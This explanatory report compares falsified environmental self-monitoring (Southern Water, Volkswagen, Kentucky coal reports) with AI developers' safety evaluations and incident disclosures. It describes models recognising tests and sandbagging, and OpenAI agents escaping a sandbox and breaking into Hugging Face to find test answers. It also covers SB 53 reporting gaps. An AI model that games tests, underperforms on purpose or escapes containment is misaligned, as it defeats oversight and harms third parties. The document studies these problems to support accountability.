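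These sums exclude damage to the company's reputation, the cost of its investigation and any criminal penalty. Ofwat also said it would have imposed a larger penalty if Southern had not cooperated. Southern addressed the motive directly by agreeing not to pay staff bonuses for personal targets on wastewater compliance in years when the company as a whole missed its commitments.

### Contaminated shellfish and a site diary

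In July 2021 a court fined Southern £90 million for 6,971 unlawful discharges of untreated sewage from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. The charges did not cover the blocked samples, although the fine is often mentioned alongside the sampling scandal. The Environment Agency had also opened a criminal investigation into those samples.

One part of the case began in November 2014, when tests on shellfish near Whitstable found high levels of bacteria that indicate faeces. *Southern Water Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2021), the judge's explanation of the fine, says that when officers visited a Southern site 16 days later, its own diary showed that the station had sent no sewage for treatment on the day before the shellfish were sampled. Southern had not reported the spills, and in the meantime an oyster company had harvested at least 9,000 oysters.

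The false reports were most blatant at Eastchurch, on the Isle of Sheppey. The works had to treat at least 219 litres of sewage a second before diverting any to its storm tanks. Someone had fixed a board across the inlet channel, which cut the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second. The flow monitor could measure no more than 200. Eastchurch consistently reported no spills to the agency, but it had 257 in six years, lasting 1,177 hours in total. An agency officer saw the storm tanks overflowing in October 2014.

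A manager told investigators that Southern had concentrated on the quality of its treated wastewater, which he called "end of pipe compliance", and paid little attention to sewage that never reached treatment. Regulators regularly sampled the treated wastewater but relied heavily on the company to tell them about the untreated sewage.

Southern blamed negligence for its failings. But when the agency's officers came to investigate, employees repeatedly refused to let them take documents or walk around sites alone. Some admitted this was a crime but said they were following instructions. A court convicted three employees of obstruction and acquitted the company of the same offence.

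In July 2026 the same judge sentenced Southern again, this time for 13 offences at two pumping stations in Margate and Broadstairs. Three of them were failures to report spills properly. The first of these spills happened on July 20, 2019, less than a month after Ofwat published its proposed penalty. *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2026) states that 32 hours and two tides passed before Southern gave the agency effective notice, so nobody could measure the harm reliably. After another spill in August 2020, the agency used incomplete information to rate the incident as low severity, and later said it might have chosen a higher category. Late reports can therefore make incidents look milder in the official record, even if every incident is eventually recorded.

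### Missed samples at other companies

The rule that counted a missing sample as a pass applied to every company in the scheme. A campaign group found that Anglian Water, which serves the east of England, missed more than 6,000 samples between 2015 and 2024, and that other companies had missed samples too.

These numbers don't show that anyone cheated. Anglian has many small rural works, where the flow can easily stop for ordinary reasons. Samplers may also find the sampling point locked or blocked, and Southern's wider review listed poor access as one of its problems. Even Southern, where staff are known to have blocked samples, rated only 29% of its no-flow events as suspicious.

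The industry's general defence is that the rules leave little room for manipulation. Water UK's *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, a statement by the water companies' trade body, points out that companies must sample at random intervals, use independent accredited laboratories and give site staff no warning. But staff at Southern easily predicted the sampling dates, even though they too were supposed to have no warning.

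The timing of the missed samples would be better evidence than their number. An investigator could check whether they were concentrated at works one bad result away from failing, whether tankers had arrived the day before, and whether the flow resumed as soon as the sampler left. Southern's review used records for several of these checks, and other companies should have similar records.

### England abandons self-monitoring

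In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the government had set up to review the industry, recommended moving away from operator self-monitoring. The government agreed the same day to end self-monitoring, according to the Water Conservators' *Briefing note on the Dec 2025 EIP* (2025).

The UK government's January 2026 white paper, *A new vision for water*, calls the replacement "Open Monitoring". Instruments would collect more of the data automatically, and the public could see it almost immediately. The government also said it would look into intelligence-led inspections and third-party checks.

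The government has not said when any of this will happen. The minister was asked for an end date in two parliamentary questions and gave none (Hardy, *Water*, 2026; Hardy, April). Hardy said in *Water Companies* (2026) that the Environment Agency had supplied only initial information about the cost. In November 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee was still waiting for the details and for a bill. Its *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls for a new regulatory framework to be in place by 2030.

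Hardly anyone defends the old system. Water UK has been asking for its abolition for several years because, it says, the public doesn't trust it. But Water UK also warns that the continuous monitors now being installed in rivers aren't precise enough to check some chemicals, such as ammonia, against permit limits, and that they cover only some of the pollutants in a permit. People will therefore still have to collect samples and send them to a laboratory.

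A second doubt is about who would do the checking. The BBC's *Water firms admit sewage monitoring damaging public trust* notes that a third-party system could put more pressure on regulators already criticised for failing to hold companies to account. The EFRA Committee worries that a new regulator working closely with the companies could become too friendly with them, and wants limits on staff moving between the two. The government has not yet decided who would choose and pay the third parties, which matters because auditors in Gujarat who depended on the plants for their income produced worthless reports.

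It is also somewhat unclear what the government is abolishing. Ministers say companies will no longer mark their own homework "on pollution incidents", but operator self-monitoring covers routine tests of treated wastewater. Companies report spills and other incidents under separate rules. Replacing the routine tests would close the loophole that Southern's staff used to block samples, but it wouldn't have prevented the report of no spills at Eastchurch.

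### An engineer on a cruise ship

Some kinds of falsification leave so little trace that only a witness can reveal them. In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* learned that the crew was pumping untreated oily waste into the sea through a hidden pipe. The engineer left the ship at Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard.

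A ship's crew must log how it disposes of oily waste in an oil record book, which serves much the same purpose as a discharge monitoring report. This ship's record book was false. American prosecutors found that the illegal discharges had begun in 2005, a year after the ship entered service. The crew had also let clean seawater into the sensor that measures oil, a version of the old practice of diluting a sample with tap water. Senior engineers on board responded to the report by removing the pipe and telling their subordinates to lie.

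Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million. The engineer who informed on the company received $1 million under the US law on ship pollution, which lets a court give an informant up to half of the fine.

The Clean Water Act offers no such reward, but it forbids employers to fire or otherwise punish workers who report violations or testify about them. A worker who is punished can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to give back the job and pay lost wages. The worker has only 30 days to complain, while someone punished for reporting fraud at a publicly traded company has 180.

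It is hard to tell how well this protection works. GAO reported in 2009 that about a fifth of complaints under the whistleblower laws the department then enforced ended in the worker's favour, nearly always through a settlement. Some of the rest were presumably unfounded. The figure also leaves out workers who missed the deadline or kept quiet because they didn't expect the law to help. A sewage-plant operator in a small town may have only one possible employer, and back pay is poor compensation for losing that job.

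### Copied reports in Kentucky

Inspectors can also expose falsification, as Maryland's did through routine visits to laboratories. In Kentucky, members of the public exposed it by reading reports already in the state's files.

In 2010 Appalachian Voices and other environmental groups examined the discharge monitoring reports of two coal companies, ICG and Frasure Creek Mining. Some of the reports repeated the measurements from an earlier period, with only the dates changed. Water draining from a mine varies with the weather and the mining under way, so a whole set of readings is very unlikely to repeat exactly. The groups announced they would sue over more than 20,000 alleged violations.

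Kentucky's regulators had received the same reports and had not noticed the repetition. They attributed it to transcription errors and proposed to settle with the two companies for a total of $660,000. Transcription errors could explain a single form, but that explanation became much harder to believe in 2014, when the groups found that Frasure Creek was again filing copied figures. This time they alleged almost 28,000 violations. That November, a judge threw out the state's earlier settlements with the company.

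A copied report doesn't show what was in the water. The true readings might have been within the limits, and the plant or its laboratory might have copied old numbers to save the cost of a test. But the companies reported many more violations after the first legal action, so at least some of the earlier figures probably hid pollution.

The groups succeeded because they could get the reports, the Clean Water Act allowed them to sue, and the fraud was careless. Someone who had changed each copied number slightly would have been much harder to catch.

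### Volkswagen's clean test results

Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in official emissions tests because their software detected the tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel stays still. The software turned the pollution controls up when it detected these conditions and down on the road. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them.

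The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions during real journeys in 2013, using equipment attached to the exhaust. The council expected the cars sold in America to be clean and wasn't looking for fraud. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW generally met the standard, so it was hard to blame the Volkswagens' results on the equipment or on the ordinary difference between roads and laboratories.

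The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator kept testing and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat emissions tests.

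Repeating the official test would not have exposed Volkswagen's falsification, because the laboratories measured the exhaust correctly and an honest tester would have got the same reassuring result.

### Who found out, and when

| Case | Who exposed it | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Water's blocked samples | The company, while answering a regulator's demand for documents | About seven years |
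| False "no spills" reports from Eastchurch | Environment Agency officers visiting the works | Nearly five years |
| *Caribbean Princess* | A newly hired engineer | Eight years |
| Frasure Creek's second set of copied reports | Environmental groups reading public files | About a year |
| Volkswagen | University researchers testing cars on the road | About five years before the results appeared, and seven before the admission |

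(The Eastchurch figure runs from January 2010, when the period covered by the charges began, to the officer's visit in October 2014.)

These cases show what people can get away with and for how long, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many other treatment works blocked samples or crews fitted hidden pipes, and the known cases aren't representative. Investigators found Southern's scheme because staff had written about it in emails. If managers at another company had arranged the same thing by telephone, lawyers searching the company's records would have found much less.

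The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Averages of the durations in the table don't reliably show how long fraud usually lasts, because undiscovered frauds have no end date.

A single case can still change how much a reader should trust other firms' reports, if those firms had the same opportunity to falsify. After Southern, a missed sample at any English works should be re-examined, because the same rule counted it as a pass. The case is much weaker evidence about American discharge reports, since a US plant that fails to take a required sample has violated its permit.

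## AI developers' safety evaluations compared with outside tests

An outsider can check a safety evaluation by running it again, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. This is harder to arrange with AI models, because outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and often have to work from the developer's own figures. As a result, a developer and an outsider have rarely answered the same question. Many of the best-documented cases involve Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which has invited outsiders to review several of its reports.

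### Just under a factor of two

Developers watch for the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic crosses its policy's threshold for this danger when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. It therefore mattered whether the speedup was above or below twofold when Anthropic published its 186-page risk report in August 2026.

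In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also showed a private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

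METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

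If the private estimate was right, the public statement was true. But it would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.2, and readers had no way to tell the two cases apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, a range that also includes 1.97.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

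METR examined Anthropic unusually closely before reaching its verdict. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, which worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave the team data on training, computing power and staff numbers, as well as test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. METR's work therefore resembles that of Beijing's carbon verifiers, who checked firms' totals against the firms' own invoices. METR could show that a public summary was more favorable than the private data, but it was less likely to find errors in the data.

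METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's own estimate. Most members judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

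This estimate is for October, so it doesn't contradict a figure below two for July. The 1.97 figure is a fairer test of the August report because it came from Anthropic's own numbers for the same period.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In November, METR could therefore only describe where the gaps were, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outside assessments can avoid this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, METR could say that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

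Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, five days after METR published, it said it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

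### How firm is the figure of two?

The main evidence METR could publish is an index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now gain points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

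The speed-up also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic's models had really been gaining 14 points a year before, the same 19 points would be a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

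Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report that the speed-up may apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to messier work.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave a much bigger number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had objected to a similar source before, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report's argument on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, which seems to have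 happened by October.

### Reviews that found less to dispute

Other outside reviews were more favorable to Anthropic. In March 2026 METR examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that could lead to disaster. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but asked for more analysis in places.

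In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly normal step forward, as was a little extra evidence from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were too few and too easy for METR to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

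This agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewer relies on the developer's information. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) mainly used scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran a few tests of its own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can find flaws in the argument, but if Anthropic had measured something badly, the reviewers would probably have repeated the mistake.

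### How a score can more than double

In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports that developers had published. In one example, a model scored 0.21 in its developer's own test, while METR got 0.51, about 2.4 times as high, on a subset of the same test.

A gap like this can arise without anyone lying. In many tests, the model works as an agent, taking a long series of steps with software tools. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 92.5% of the time, it finishes the task 21% of the time. If better tools raise its success rate at each step to 96.7%, it finishes 51% of the time. A clearer error message or a longer time limit might be enough to make that difference.

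Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a test computer on each try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A developer could report the first figure and an outsider the second, and both would be correct. Which figure is more relevant depends on the danger. The second is more relevant to hacking, because a hacker can try repeatedly and will know when an attack has worked. It is less relevant to questions about growing a virus, because someone who gets ten different answers may not be able to tell which one is right.

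But elicitation may not explain the whole gap between 0.21 and 0.51, because METR used only some of the tasks. If a model scores 0.5 on half of a test and zero on the rest, its average is 0.25. An outsider who ran only that first half would report 0.5 without eliciting better performance.

When that review was written, the complaint was that developers might be getting low scores by not trying hard enough. Now some tests are too easy to be useful, however the developer runs them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning its models score close to the maximum. METR had the same problem with Mythos 5. This is partly why the argument over Anthropic's speed-up relied on internal trends and interviews, which are harder for an outsider to repeat than a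 test.

### Strong models and safe models

Developers often measure much the same skill when they market a model and when they test it for danger, but they want a high score for marketing and a low one on the danger test. For example, a model that is good at finding bugs in a customer's software is also good at finding ways into someone else's. To market the model, a developer has a strong incentive to give it the best tools and several attempts. If the model scores high on a danger test, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or delay the release, so it has less reason to keep improving the set-up after the model fails at the task.

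This can happen without bad faith, because a team with a launch date will naturally look harder for faults in a test whose result counts against launching than in one whose result supports it. If a developer published the tools and number of attempts behind its two sets of scores, readers could compare them to look for this problem.

Companies can also have an incentive to exaggerate a model's dangers, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and some investors were probably pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. An alarming admission about a model's abilities is therefore less convincing than a factory's admission that it broke its permit limit, which doesn't help the factory's sales.

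Admissions of carelessness are more convincing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of that risk upward. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to, but cautioned that it might have left out the worst.

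### What system cards leave out

Readers need to know how a developer got a low score before they can judge it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the system cards for three models from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin was also the standard's lead author.

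Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any card. No card included a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Coverage of individual tests was worse. For any one test, Google's card fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

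Some of the omitted information mattered. Google compared Gemini with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the comparisons is unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version of the test.

The format of the same test, which covers laboratory work with viruses, also affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to find every correct answer.

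| Who ran the test | What the model had to do | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio | Find all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's figures are higher than SecureBio's, so it wasn't making its models look less knowledgeable. But its version of the test showed no difference between o3 and the older o1, while SecureBio's showed a clear improvement. OpenAI's version was easier, and scores on it may have been too close to the maximum to show progress. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's system card, which also used an earlier set of questions, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. It could still have warned readers that its format might hide progress, as it did when it changed the format of another test.

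The cards that Reed and colleagues chose were among the most detailed of their time. They chose them partly because some other companies had published too little to compare, or no report at all for their leading models. Developers share more details privately with government testers, such as national AI safety institutes, but that doesn't help members of the public interpret the cards.

A card published only at release comes late if the developer has already been using the model for months, and a model that is never released may not get a card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appeared more powerful than the company's best public model. Readers learned about the internal model from the August risk report.

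### Thresholds that move

When a developer reports that a model is below a danger threshold, the reader also needs to know whether the threshold has changed. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, public documents that describe how they will test their models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found. It traces 710 commitments through successive versions and examines whether each developer, in its own account of a revision, told readers what had changed.

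Zhu uses a strict and a lenient measure:

strict rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes 20 material changes. It explains seven properly, mentions seven only in vague terms such as "we have updated our approach to security", and leaves out six. The strict rate counts both the vague mentions and the omissions, which gives 65%. The lenient rate counts only the omissions, which gives 30%. The real figures were 64% and 30%.

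Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict measure, developers failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Carelessness alone should have produced closer figures, but the difference doesn't prove that developers meant to hide anything. A company may announce a new promise because it is proud of it, and drop an old one during a rewrite without thinking it worth mentioning.

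The figure of three-quarters is probably a little high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment weaker in one way and stronger in another. A Claude AI model first coded the documents, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 cases individually. No other person coded the documents independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed well with one another, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is correct.

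Developers differ greatly in how they disclose revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each of the last five revisions of its main framework, so readers can find every change. xAI published no account of the changes in any of its four revisions. On nine occasions, a developer changed a document but kept the same address or version label, so two people citing it could have read different text.

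Reports can be hard to compare when a developer changes its risk thresholds, even if it discloses the change. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds that were updated since the previous report, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A "low" rating in August may therefore not mean the same thing as a "low" rating in February.

### When the model recognises the test

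Safety tests assume that a model behaves as it would in ordinary use. But tests often look artificial. The companies have made-up names, the secret file is easy to find, and the temptation to misbehave arrives at a convenient moment. Models have also learned from a lot of text about AI testing. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect safety tests without anyone intending it.

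Testers usually look for signs that a model is strategically underperforming in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had another AI system read this reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, although the monitoring caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, so this check also relied partly on the developer.

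Developers cannot easily tell how often models recognise tests, because a model can suspect one without writing it down. Counts of written suspicions are therefore best treated as minimums. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 600 of 1,000 test runs. It behaves well in all 600 and badly in eight of the other 400. The developer would report bad behaviour in 0.8% of runs, although the rate is 2% when the model suspects nothing. If the model mentions its suspicion in only 200 runs, leaving those out raises the reported rate only to 1%. Anthropic lists four limitations of its case on misalignment, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

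A model's behaviour outside planned tests can reveal problems the tests missed. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

### How large is the error?

Only three of these comparisons have two sets of figures, either from the developer and someone else or from the developer's public and private accounts. In all three, the developer's published figures made its model look less capable, or its progress slower, than the other figures did. That could easily be chance. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all three would point in the reassuring direction one time in eight. People are also more likely to write about a striking disagreement than about a test that gave the expected result.

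On balance, a low score in a developer's danger test is more likely to be too low than too high. Poor tools, too few attempts and deliberate underperformance all lower the score. Fewer things raise it, though multiple-choice questions can, as can the model having seen the answers in training. It is therefore safest to treat a low score as a minimum.

The size of the error is much less certain. One score was too low by a factor of up to 2.4, though some of that may be due to the choice of tasks. The speed-up was hardly misstated, since 1.97 is less than two, but Anthropic's wording concealed how close it was to two. These cases are too few and too different to average. They are also weak evidence about developers that give outsiders no access, whose reports could be better or worse than Anthropic's.

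Errors in a score don't always change the conclusion. For example, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the pace of Anthropic's research but agreed that the risk from its July models was low.

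## What AI developers disclose about incidents

Outsiders with enough access can repeat a safety evaluation, but an incident happens once, and the developer often has the only record of it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. But most of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from reports that developers probably didn't have to make.

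### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers design and publish their own safety practices, and the state can check their claims.

The law covers developers of the most powerful models and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed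 to bring out that behaviour is excluded.

According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice explains how. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the code's duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

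| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
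| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No automatic publication |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who work on these risks | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive |

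The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives California's deadlines, eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives New York's deadline and fines, and the law firm BCLP gives the European deadlines.

An incident report to California can be very short. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York will require the same four things. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so the public can't tell how many the state has received until the first yearly summary comes out.

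SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York can also fine developers for false statements, and the EU can fine them for misleading answers to official requests. These rules leave room for underreporting. For example, a Californian developer that understates how often its models escape from tests hasn't clearly misstated a catastrophic risk.

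California's whistleblower protection is also narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The law now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model had reached the internet might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts.

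### Why the largest breach probably didn't count

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that California's law arguably didn't require a report of this incident. Nobody was hurt, so only the law's fourth category could apply. That category requires deception, and the agents may have deceived OpenAI or may simply have used every method available without trying to hide it. The category excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out, but this exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show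 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since it caused only limited financial damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding this kind of test. That description omits the law's fourth category and overstates the exclusion, but the practical result was the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that none of the summer's incidents triggered SB 53.

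Arnold and Llerena also object to the law's design because a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until someone has investigated. The law makes these findings a condition of reporting, although a report is meant to start the investigation.

The EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the case better. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2. The agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

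### An early complaint and a lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a model release rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

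After the Hugging Face breach, California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on November 16. The suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

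If so, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents that OpenAI knew about. This is a rare estimate of how much a developer leaves out, though no court has tested it. The unpublished incidents may have been milder than the published ones, and no law clearly required OpenAI to publish them. But the total excludes any incidents that OpenAI missed.

The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be about $265,000. Courts can instead count each person a company misled as a violation, which would make the penalty far larger.

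### Who noticed the break-ins

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI and the California Attorney General disagree about how OpenAI found out about the break-in at Hugging Face, though in both accounts Hugging Face noticed it first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face.

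Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI made this public in an August technical report that it didn't have to publish and that made it look worse.

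OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude was looking for a secret file on a practice network and had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

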